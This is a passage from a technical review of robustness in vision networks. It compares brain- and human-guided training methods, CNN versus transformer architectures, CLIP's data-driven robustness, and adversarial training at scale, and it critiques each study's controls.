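Ji, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Vision at A Glance*, modelled two pathways from the retina to the brain, a fast one for coarse information and a slow one for detail. A shallow network receives blurred grey images, a deeper network receives the full images, and a memory network learns which features of the two occur together. When noise disrupts the fine features, the memory network uses the coarse ones to restore them. On CIFAR-10, this made the deeper network more resistant to random noise and to a single-step gradient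 attack.

No one appears to have tested these three robustness claims with an adaptive evaluation. Such a test would aim coarse perturbations at the blurred input and fine ones at the sharp input, and would check whether the adjustable blur or the memory network interferes with the gradient. The glimpse-based GFNet also appears to lack such a test. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* tested it on adversarial images made for other networks.

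## Experiments that teach human structure through training

Some networks, like the part-based classifier MPM, keep a standard architecture and get their human-like bias from training. Researchers have trained them to match brain recordings or people's judgements of pictures, or under blurry conditions like those in which infants learn to see. With these soft priors, a researcher can replace the human data with scrambled data, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the gain in robustness remains. This control is hard to run on a redesigned architecture.

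### A second term in the loss

Most of these methods minimise

task error + α × mismatch.

The task error is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The mismatch measures how far the network's internal activity, or a judgement derived from it, is from data recorded from people or animals. The number α sets how much the mismatch counts. In a study that used human brain scans, the full expression for *N* training images was

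(1/*N*) Σᵢ [ ℓ(*t*(*z*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + α ‖*n*(*z*ᵢ) − *b*(*x*ᵢ)‖² ].

Here *z*ᵢ is the activity of the network's last hidden layer in response to image *x*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is the correct label. Two small output layers, called heads, take *z*ᵢ as input. The task head *t* predicts the label, and the neural head *n* predicts the brain's response *b*(*x*ᵢ). ℓ scores the predicted label, and the last term sums the squared errors in the predicted response.

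Suppose two sets of weights both give a task error of 0.2, but their mismatches are 4 and 1. Ordinary training doesn't favour either set. If the mismatch is multiplied by α = 0.1 and added to the task error, the totals are 0.6 and 0.3, so training favours the second. The neural head is needed only during training, so the researchers remove it before testing.

Training a network to predict an extra target can help even if the target carries no information about human vision, because it keeps the network from overfitting to the labels. The usual control pairs each image with the brain's response to a different image, which preserves the overall statistics of the recordings but removes their information about the image they are paired with.

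### Recordings from animals

The first experiments used V1 responses to guide training. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* describes two of them. Li and colleagues (2019) used responses from mice and made a network more robust, and Safarani and colleagues (2021) used responses from macaques and improved accuracy on images with common corruptions. Federer and colleagues (2020) found that V1 guidance improved their network's accuracy and its tolerance of wrong training labels, but random data with similar statistics worked about as well. This casts doubt on whether the improvements came from anything specific to V1.

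Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from six macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the other end of the visual processing hierarchy. They then fine-tuned CORnet-S, a recurrent CNN already trained on ImageNet, to match the recordings while still classifying objects. They trained 30 networks, using six loss weights with five random starts each. Networks that better matched IT in animals held out of training also behaved more like people and were more robust to adversarial attacks.

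The attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 1/1020, the same limit as in the earlier V1 survey. The gains carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to categories missing from the IT recordings. A general human-like bias should have helped with those categories too.

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, ran a stricter test on common corruptions. They trained CORnet-Z, the smallest network in the CORnet family, on CIFAR-100 and matched its V1, V4 and IT layers to macaque recordings from 166 V1 neurons, 88 V4 sites and 168 IT sites. They trained each version ten times, compared it with an unguided network that had the same starting weights and data order, and corrected for testing 19 corruptions.

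They also compared three ways of measuring the mismatch. DCCA passes the network's activity and the brain recordings through small networks and maximises the correlation between their outputs. VICReg pulls the network's and the brain's representations of each picture together while keeping the representations varied across pictures. InfoNCE favours network activity that is closer to the brain's response to the same picture than to its responses to other pictures. The table gives the results when all three areas guided the network.

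| Measure of mismatch | Corruptions with a significant gain over no guidance | Effect of shuffling the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA | 0 of 19 | Large losses on all 19 |
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | Significant losses on 9 |
| InfoNCE | 1 of 19 | None |

With DCCA, correct recordings were much better than shuffled ones but no better than no recordings, so shuffling must have done harm. A comparison with shuffled data alone would have made DCCA look like a success. With InfoNCE, the small gain didn't depend on pairing pictures with the right responses. Only VICReg did better with correct recordings than with either shuffled recordings or none. Its gains were on contrast, saturation, fog and frost, which all change the contrast or colour of a picture. The guided networks had no reliable advantage on blur or random noise.

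Jain and colleagues had expected several areas together to do better than one. They tested this only with DCCA as the mismatch measure, and the only significant gains came from IT alone, on pixelated and heavily compressed images. Their networks were also weak classifiers, with about 45 per cent accuracy on clean images. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the controls than about how much neural guidance could help with larger networks and more recordings.

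### Guidance from successive areas of the human brain

If the processing hierarchy builds up robustness step by step, guidance from later areas should help more than guidance from earlier ones. Shao, Ma and colleagues tested this with the loss above in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024). They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution fMRI scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. The main results come from the person with the cleanest data, and three others showed a similar pattern.

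That person had seen 9,841 of the available pictures, far too few to train a classifier. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-18 on 8,859 of them to estimate a brain area's response to any photograph, and checked its predictions on the other 982. They made seven such predictors, for V1, V2, V4 and the later areas LO, VO, PHC and TO. Each guided a separate ResNet-18 as it learned 50 ImageNet categories.

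Four more networks served as controls. One had no guidance, and one had to match the output of an untrained predictor with random weights. The other two were guided by V1 or TO responses that were paired with the wrong images.

All seven guided networks kept more of their accuracy under attack than the controls, which were about equally fragile. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, LO, VO and PHC helped more still, and TO helped most. The order was the same under five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, and when the group reused the networks to write captions. It also held on CIFAR-100, though the gains were smaller. The shuffled controls rule out the explanation that counts against much of the V1 work, because the benefit depended on matching the responses to the right pictures.

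Gradient masking is also less of a concern than with VOneNet or CNN-F, because once the neural head is removed, the network under attack is an ordinary ResNet-18 without noise or feedback. The guided networks did have smoother losses, which changed less steeply around each image. To test whether smoothness alone explained their robustness, Shao and colleagues made five unguided networks smoother by penalising large weights. The brain-guided networks resisted perturbations computed on the unguided network better than equally smooth networks without guidance did.

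The main measure was accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images. This ratio can favour a less accurate classifier. For example, a network that falls from 80 to 40 per cent scores 0.50, while one that falls from 60 to 33 per cent scores 0.55 despite getting fewer attacked images right. A later analysis trained each version of the guided networks five times and measured plain accuracy under attack. It found the same rise in robustness from early to late areas.

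The reason the later areas helped more is less clear. TO gave the best results, but it is a motion-sensitive region that researchers seldom study for object recognition. It also had the least noisy scans and the most accurate predictor. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether TO's advantage comes from its function or from the quality of its data.

The design of the network may also have favoured the later areas. All seven areas guided the same final layer, which comes after a step that averages over all positions. Much of V1's activity depends on where an edge is, so a layer without this information cannot match it well. In the study by Federer and colleagues, V1 data helped only when they guided an early layer, and made the network worse than the baseline when they guided later ones. Matching each area to a suitable layer would show how much of the ranking depends on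 the choice of layer.

The controls also don't include a non-human teacher. The late layers of an ordinary trained network group pictures by what they show, as late visual areas do. If guidance from such a network worked as well as guidance from TO, the benefit would come from a richer description of the picture than a single label provides, not from anything specific to human vision.

### Coarse patterns and the "human channel"

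One proposed explanation is that brain guidance simply teaches a network to ignore fine detail. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles, each made of one light and one dark stripe, that fit across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest pattern has 112 cycles of 2 pixels each, while a pattern with 3.5 cycles has 64 pixels per cycle. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a scene and high frequencies carry texture, which attacks often exploit.

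Another candidate is a narrow band of middle frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues reported in 2023 that people recognise objects mainly through frequencies within one octave, a range whose upper limit is twice its lower one. Noise inside this "human channel" badly disrupted recognition but had little effect outside it. Networks that relied more on the same band also tended to be more robust.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both explanations. They first attacked the brain-guided networks and measured how the perturbations' energy was distributed across spatial frequencies. Because the size of each perturbation is limited, an attack concentrates it at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, which shows which frequencies the network relies on. The table gives the rank correlation, across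 ten networks, between the change in a network's reliance on a frequency band and its gain in robustness.

| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 does not establish causation, because anything that changes steadily from V1-guided to TO-guided networks would correlate with robustness in this sample. The group therefore trained new ResNet-18s to rely on chosen bands, without using any brain data. In 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, they kept the chosen band intact and shifted the stripes of all the other bands by random amounts, which destroys the structure those bands carry without changing their strength.

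Pushing networks towards the human channel made them less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger push made them worse. Pushing them towards both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness, while pushing them towards low frequencies alone helped a little. One low-frequency network, trained with the same recipe as the brain-guided networks, shifted its reliance about twice as far as they did but was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network guided by LO.

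Reliance on coarse patterns can therefore explain at most part of the gain. The case against the human channel is slightly weaker than the text suggests, because the researchers' filter, by the formula they give, passes the most at about 23 cycles per image, below the band's lower edge of 28, and very little near 56. However, they confirmed that the networks' reliance rose in the intended range, and scrambling the human channel on its own hurt robustness less than scrambling the lowest frequencies did.

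Training networks to use particular frequencies also evidently did little to make them resemble the brain. The group compared which pictures each network treated as similar with which pictures produced similar activity in V1, V4 and TO. Most of the networks scored close to an unguided one.

Shao's group favours a geometric explanation instead. A network's responses to all possible pictures of dogs form a cloud of points in its activity space, called the category's manifold. If the dog and cat manifolds are compact and a flat boundary can separate them, a small change to a picture is less likely to move its point from one manifold to the other. The 2025 revision of the fMRI study, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, reports that manifolds become smaller and easier to separate along the human visual hierarchy, that guided networks inherit these properties,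 and that the properties predict the gains in robustness. Guiding networks with only the manifolds, not the detailed responses, reproduced the same rise in robustness from early to late areas.

That last result comes from an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the frequency correlations. It also makes brain data look less essential, because an engineer could write a loss that rewards compact, well-separated categories without using brain scans. The feature-averaging theorems suggest a similar benefit from finer labels. Human data may still be a good guide to which images a model should represent as similar.

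### AligNet and the category hierarchy

People's judgements of similarity can also guide training, without brain scans. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, November 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used these judgements to teach networks the category hierarchy, which the usual training objective leaves out.

The source of the human data is THINGS, a collection with millions of "odd one out" judgements. Each participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others. For a network, the equivalent is to find the most similar pair and reject the remaining picture. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of its representations of pictures *i* and *j*, then the probability that it rejects picture *k* is

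*P*(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)].

Suppose the similarities are 4 for terrier and spaniel, 2 for terrier and cat, and 1 for spaniel and cat. The network picks the cat as the odd one out with a probability of 84 per cent, the spaniel with 11 per cent and the terrier with 4 per cent. Unlike a single answer, these probabilities also show how uncertain the choice is.

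Even millions of judgements cover too few pictures to retrain a large network safely, so the researchers worked through a teacher:

1. They took SigLIP, a large vision model trained on captioned images, and froze its weights.
2. They fitted a small adjustment to its output so that its odd-one-out choices matched people's, with a penalty for changing the original representation too much.
3. They used this teacher to judge new sets of three pictures, drawn from about a million photographs. The resulting dataset is AligNet.
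4. They fine-tuned other pretrained vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements from people at several levels of the hierarchy. Some sets of pictures spanned clearly different broad groups, some showed only closely related things, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. The students' answers and uncertainty were both closer to people's than the original models' were. The students also generalised better on other tasks, including tests of distribution shift. This fits the survey by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in which the most human-aligned models also performed best under such shifts, and goes further because the researchers changed the alignment themselves.

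The students' gains are harder to attribute to the human judgements because the teacher, SigLIP, learned from far more pictures than some of the students had seen, and a student can improve simply by imitating a stronger model. Comparing students of the adjusted teacher with students of the same teacher before its adjustment isolates the effect of the human judgements. The improvement under distribution shift is also little evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations, which can exploit directions in the activity space that no odd-one-out question tests.

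### Where people look for evidence

Thomas Fel and colleagues compared networks with people on a different behaviour in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022). The human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which players uncover the parts of a picture that best identify the object. Averaging the choices of many players gives a map of which parts are most useful. For a photograph of a snow monkey, the map might be brightest on the face.

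A network's version of this map comes from its gradient, which shows how much each pixel affects the score of the correct label. Among 84 networks, Fel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones relied on less human-like evidence. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds the difference between the two maps to the loss. It measures this difference at several resolutions so that small errors of position aren't penalised. Harmonised networks relied on more human-like evidence and were more accurate than the same architectures trained the ordinary way.

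*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) examined whether harmonisation changes how attacks work. It proposes that a successful attack on a robust model should need a large change to the image, and that the change should fall on features people find diagnostic. As networks improved on ImageNet, attacks on them had to be larger but also fell less often on those features. Harmonised networks did well by both standards. The hope is that an attack on the monkey's face will also change what people see, and so will no longer be deceptive.

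A network could meet the second standard without being robust, because an attack can change the pixels of a face without making it look like another animal's face, and the network could still fail after a change too faint for anyone to notice. In the re-test of Fort's defence, too, the perturbations made sense to people but robust accuracy was not high. The effect of training with ClickMe maps may also come simply from marking the object and not its surroundings, which is mostly what the maps do. Training with plain outlines of objects, or with maps taken from other pictures of the same category, would show how much the players' finer choices contribute.

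### Learning to see in stages

People also differ from networks in what they see while they are learning. A newborn's vision is blurred, nearly colourless and insensitive to faint contrast, and it takes years to mature. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) turns measurements of this process into a training schedule. An otherwise ordinary network starts on images degraded to match an infant's vision. Sharpness, contrast and colour then improve during training, following the measured course of human development.

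According to the abstract, the networks rely on shape more than any previously reported model, recognise abstract shapes better, and are more resistant to both corruptions and adversarial attacks. They outperformed much larger models trained on far more data. The training used no brain recordings or human judgements of individual pictures, so the prior lies entirely in the images and their order.

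As with foveation, some of this benefit could come from training on degraded images in any order. Training on the same degradations in random or reversed order would test whether the developmental order matters, and using an invented schedule with the same average blur would test whether the human curves matter. The 2026 frequency study is a reason for caution, because replacing part of the training set with blurred images did not make its ResNet-18s more adversarially robust. However, the study mixed in the blurred images throughout training and did not copy the infant's changes in contrast and colour.

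*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) also trains networks in stages, but bases them on David Marr's theory of adult vision, in which the visual system works out boundaries and surfaces before it identifies objects. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar representations for two altered views of the same picture, usually skips that first step. The researchers added an earlier round of training on boundaries and surface properties. A ResNet-18 then learned about twice as fast, and the final networks were better at recognising objects, estimating depth and handling unfamiliar images.

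The human structure here is Marr's order of processing, not data from people. Any useful preparatory task might speed up later learning, so the strongest test would be to train the network on the same two tasks in the opposite order, or on both at once. Faster learning is also separate from robustness, because a better starting point can save computing time even if the network ends up equally easy to fool.

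### Whether the prior has to be in the architecture

Shao's fMRI experiment refutes the strict claim that only a brain-like architecture can make a network more robust in a brain-like way. When the attack begins, the guided and unguided networks have the same ResNet-18 architecture and differ only in their weights. The TO-guided network also used shape for more of its cue-conflict decisions than the unguided one, which is further evidence against Kayyam's claim about feedforward CNNs.

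But all of these methods start from networks that already have built-in structure. The ResNets had local filters, shared weights and a sequence of stages, and the V1 results of Federer and colleagues depended on which stage was trained to match V1. The training objective may work best when the architecture already has a part suited to learning what the objective rewards.

Some human properties may also be difficult to teach. The 2026 study could only shift a whole network's preference towards a frequency band, whereas cells in V1 are individually tuned, partly by their wiring. In earlier work by Li and colleagues, a fixed blurring filter improved robustness more clearly than training with altered images did for Shao's group. That comparison is confounded, because a filter in front of the network changes the gradients an attacker uses. Running adaptive attacks on a network with a built-in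 frequency preference and on one that learned the same preference would directly test whether it matters how the network acquires it.

A fixed front-end processes every picture in the same way, including pictures unlike any in the training set, whereas a prior learned from recordings extends only to the kinds of pictures the recordings cover. In the macaque IT study, for example, the gains did not carry over to new categories.

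## Comparing architecture with data, scale and adversarial training

Researchers can try to make a classifier more robust by changing its architecture, collecting more varied images, training a larger network or training on images altered to fool it. To find out how much architecture contributes, they compare different designs while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They have done this most thoroughly for CNNs and ViTs, whose built-in assumptions differ sharply because only CNNs are restricted to local connections from the first layer.

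### CNNs and transformers trained alike

In early 2021, several groups reported that ViTs were much more robust than CNNs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights to a ViT with about 86 million, and the two models were trained on different data with different methods. Bai's group instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT with about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs and reached clean accuracies of 76.9 and 76.8 per cent.

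Neither network got a single image right under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255. The group then trained both adversarially at that limit.

| Network | Activation function | Clean images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which makes the gradients less useful for adversarial training, while GELU's slope changes gradually. Replacing ReLU with GELU added 9.1 points and closed the gap between the two networks.

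According to the abstract, CNNs become as robust as transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipes. This is misleading for adversarial perturbations, because the transformers' optimiser made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse and their stronger image augmentation made it unstable. The activation function, which is part of the architecture, did affect robustness, although the choice between convolution and attention made no difference.

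DeiT-S resisted adversarial patches better than ResNet-50 because of differences in their training images. Under an attack that could cover up to a tenth of the picture with four patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7 per cent accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7 per cent. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, its accuracy reached 49.1 per cent, and adding a second kind of image alteration raised this to 52.4 per cent.

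DeiT-S kept an advantage on unfamiliar images. Its mean corruption error was 48.0, against 57.9 for ResNet-50. The best training recipe that Bai and colleagues found for the ResNet lowered its error to 52.3, closing more than half of the gap, and they concluded that self-attention explained the rest. They also cited ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where DeiT-S scored 12.2 per cent and the best ResNet-50 scored 6.3. However, ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so the test puts that network at a disadvantage. In a longer training run, DeiT-S and the larger ResNet-101 had nearly equal clean accuracy, and their corruption errors differed by 3.0 points.

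*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) showed that transformers' remaining advantage on unfamiliar images doesn't require attention. The researchers gave CNNs three features of transformers: a first layer that cuts the image into patches, wider filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The modified CNNs matched or beat transformers on these images.

### Each family at its best

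Training convolutional networks and transformers with the same recipe can handicap one of them. When Bai's group trained DeiT-S adversarially with the ResNet's recipe, its accuracy under a 100-step attack fell by 8.4 points. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, therefore compared networks that were each trained with the recipe that suited them best. All the networks in the table below were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset than the usual ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions such as cartoons and sculptures.

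| Network | Weights | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152×4 (older CNN) | 936 million | 78.2% | 67.1% | 47.6% | 35.1% | 30.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L (newer CNN) | 196 million | 86.3% | 76.8% | 64.6% | 50.1% | 58.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 84.4% | 74.3% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 195 million | 85.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 48.9% | 59.5% |

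ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are within 1.3 points of each other on every test, while the two CNNs are 17 points apart on ImageNet-R. The label "CNN" or "transformer" is therefore a poor guide to robustness. The labels have also become less meaningful because each family now includes models with features of the other. ConvNeXt uses many design choices from transformers. Swin restricts attention to small windows and combines them in stages, which makes it closer to the visual system's processing hierarchy than a plain ViT. Swin-L also beats ViT-L/16 on all five tests, but it is more accurate on ordinary images too and differs in other ways, so we can't tell from the table whether its hierarchy is the reason.

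Small technical choices can have larger effects than the architecture. Pinto and colleagues raised the accuracy of another BiT network on ImageNet-A from 27 to 53 per cent by changing only how they prepared the test images.

They also tested whether attention makes a network use more of the evidence in a picture. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, and either half was enough to determine the label. Swapping the digits at random reduced the accuracy of every CNN and transformer to roughly chance, while accuracy stayed above 95 per cent when the photographs were swapped. Both families had learned to use the digit, which was easier, and ignored the photograph.

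Later comparisons still tend to favour transformers, but their controls are weaker than Bai's. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compared versions of CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions. Some versions use ResNets and others use ViTs, but OpenAI trained them all on the same data. The ViTs mostly had lower corruption errors across six fields, including driving and medical imaging. But the models also differed in size, and ViT-B/32, one of the smaller ViTs, did worse than ResNet-101 on photographs of food and factory parts.

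*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) likewise reports that ViTs rely on more robust features than CNNs, but that the best CNNs can be comparably robust. It found no relationship between robustness and the number of weights. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, CNNs and ViTs trained only on ImageNet did about equally badly on fragmented outlines, averaging 32.5 and 31.2 per cent respectively, a difference that chance could explain.

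### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts. If the trend predicts 60 per cent and a model scores 66, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

The prediction comes from a line fitted after converting accuracies to log-odds, because a straight line through the raw percentages would fit poorly near 0 and 100. In the simplest case, the shift divides the odds of a correct answer by a fixed number, say 2.67. A model with 80 per cent accuracy on the original set has odds of 4 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. A model with 90 per cent has odds of 9 to 1, which become about 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent. If the second model scores 74 per cent on the shifted set, its effective robustness is −3 points, although it gets more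 of the shifted images right than the model that scored 66.

Taori's group tested 204 ImageNet models and found that for most of them, whatever their architecture, accuracy on the standard test set closely predicted accuracy under natural shifts. Training methods that improved accuracy on artificial corruptions often brought little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy above that prediction, on new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets.

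Artificial corruptions may be a better guide to real bad weather than to new collections of photographs, though this depends on the type of weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Across networks, the average score on 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on real scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.87 between scores in artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between changes in brightness and real night scenes. These correlations are probably inflated because they don't correct for accuracy on ordinary images. The gains and losses that brain-inspired classifiers show in artificial fog are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in real fog.

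### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, had far higher effective robustness than earlier models. Its largest version had the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-101, 76.2 per cent, but classified 60.2 per cent of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, compared with 25.2 per cent for the ResNet. The cause was unclear because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways.

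Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and CLIP's contrastive loss. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, they recovered the original Flickr text for over 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a model on these pairs in the same way as CLIP. The model was not unusually robust, as it should have been if captions were the cause. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

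Two later studies examined what this variety consists of. Hundreds of millions of web images probably include many sketches and cartoons, in which case the test images are not new kinds of image for CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the training images that most resembled the test images, until CLIP's training set was no closer to them than ImageNet is. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images are not enough to explain CLIP's robustness.

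Their second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles from the training data. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the group concluded that examples in the right style explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. CLIP benefits greatly from having seen sketches, though it doesn't need to have seen one similar to the terrier sketch it is classifying. People may benefit in the same way, since most have seen many drawings before taking part in an experiment.

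This result affects how to interpret the gains from human-like training. For example, some of the AligNet students' gain under distribution shift could come from the variety of images their teacher saw.

### Larger datasets and larger networks

Variety and quantity usually increase together, but a survey of recent models suggests that quantity alone has a modest effect. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the image changes. For a training set of *x* images, the average rate in per cent followed

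55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(*x*).

Ten times as many images therefore lowers the rate by about 3 points. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, an 18,000-fold increase, lowers it from about 36 to 23 per cent. Ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4 points, about as much as that whole increase in images. The formula may overestimate even the small benefit of data, because it doesn't account for models trained on more images also tending to be larger.

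Curated data did better than larger volumes of data. DINOv2-G, which trained without labels on a curated dataset, had the lowest rate, 10.3 per cent. The best SigLIP models nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as much data. SwinV2-L reached 16.8 per cent with only ImageNet and ImageNet-21k, which Zimmerli and colleagues took as a sign that architecture and training procedure can make up for a small dataset.

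The "attacks" in the paper included common corruptions, artistic renditions, and geometric patterns laid over the picture. None of them used the network's gradients or limited the size of the change, so despite the paper's title, these results have little to do with adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. A model that correctly classifies a cartoon or a picture overlaid with a grid of coloured shapes can still fail completely against adversarial perturbations limited to 4/255.

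### Adversarial training at scale

Classifiers have become more robust to small computed perturbations mainly through adversarial training with more data and larger networks. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, tracks this progress on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) trained the same CNN design with and without extra photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) used that design but added generated images. *Robust Principles* (Peng et al., 2023) changed the design. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) scaled up both the network and the training.

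| Network | Extra training images | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | None | 57.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | 500,000 photographs | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 50 million generated images | 70.7% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 (Peng) | 50 million generated images | 71.1% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | Generated images | 73.7% |

Extra data alone added 8.7 points in Gowal's comparison. Replacing the photographs with a much larger number of generated images coincided with a further gain of 4.8 points, although Wang's group also changed some details of the training. The redesigned architecture added 0.4 points. Bartoldson's network, with a clean accuracy of 93.7 per cent, was the strongest adversarially trained entry in late 2024.

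ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test on it with the smaller limit of 4/255. For *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), Liu, Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer, Swin-L, that scored 59.6 per cent and was still among the leaders in late 2024. Their CNN, ConvNeXt-L, scored 58.5 per cent, so the choice of architecture made a difference of about 1 point. The part-based classifier MPM gained about the same amount from its part labels at the same limit.

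Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the number of training images and the quality of any generated images. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will grow slowly and level off near 90 per cent, so further large gains from scale are impractical.

The group then showed people the attacked images that had fooled its best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent. Zimmerli and colleagues note in their summary of this work that this is partly because some attacked images are invalid, meaning that they also look like something else to people.

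Fort had used two examples to criticise the benchmark for counting invalid images. Bartoldson's experiment supports his criticism and estimates how common these images are. If about 10 per cent of the images are invalid, the best network is about 16 points below a perfect score instead of 26. But the estimate is based on a small group of people and on attacks against a very robust network. An ordinary network fails after much smaller changes that leave the picture looking the same, so invalid images don't explain its errors.

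### Searching for a robust architecture

The redesign by Peng and colleagues follows three principles: keep the ratio of depth to width within a certain range, begin with overlapping convolutions instead of separate patches, and use smooth activation functions together with blocks that adjust the strength of each channel. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* recommends beginning with patches instead. The two recommendations needn't conflict, because Peng's concerns adversarial perturbations and the other concerns unfamiliar images.

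These three principles, none of which comes from the study of human vision, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet. Architecture can therefore add worthwhile robustness to adversarial training, particularly on larger images. But the gain at the top of the CIFAR-10 table was only 0.4 points, so the benefit may shrink when a strong network already has plenty of data.

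Another approach is to search for architectures that are robust before any adversarial training. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, argue that adversarial training during a search hides what the architecture contributes. They used a program to evolve CNNs for CIFAR-10, starting from an existing design called NSGA-Net. In each of five runs, the program evaluated 400 candidates. It trained each one for at most 30 minutes without adversarial training, then scored it on clean accuracy and on resistance to a single-step attack.

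After longer ordinary training, the winning network kept 47.9 per cent of its correct answers under the single-step attack, compared with 39.7 per cent for NSGA-Net. Under a 20-step attack of the same size, it kept 0.1 per cent and NSGA-Net kept 0.0 per cent. The search had found networks that resist the weak attack used for scoring, but almost none of that resistance carried over to the stronger one. Valentim and colleagues chose the weak attack deliberately, because a strong one would have given every candidate a score near zero, leaving no useful differences to select on.

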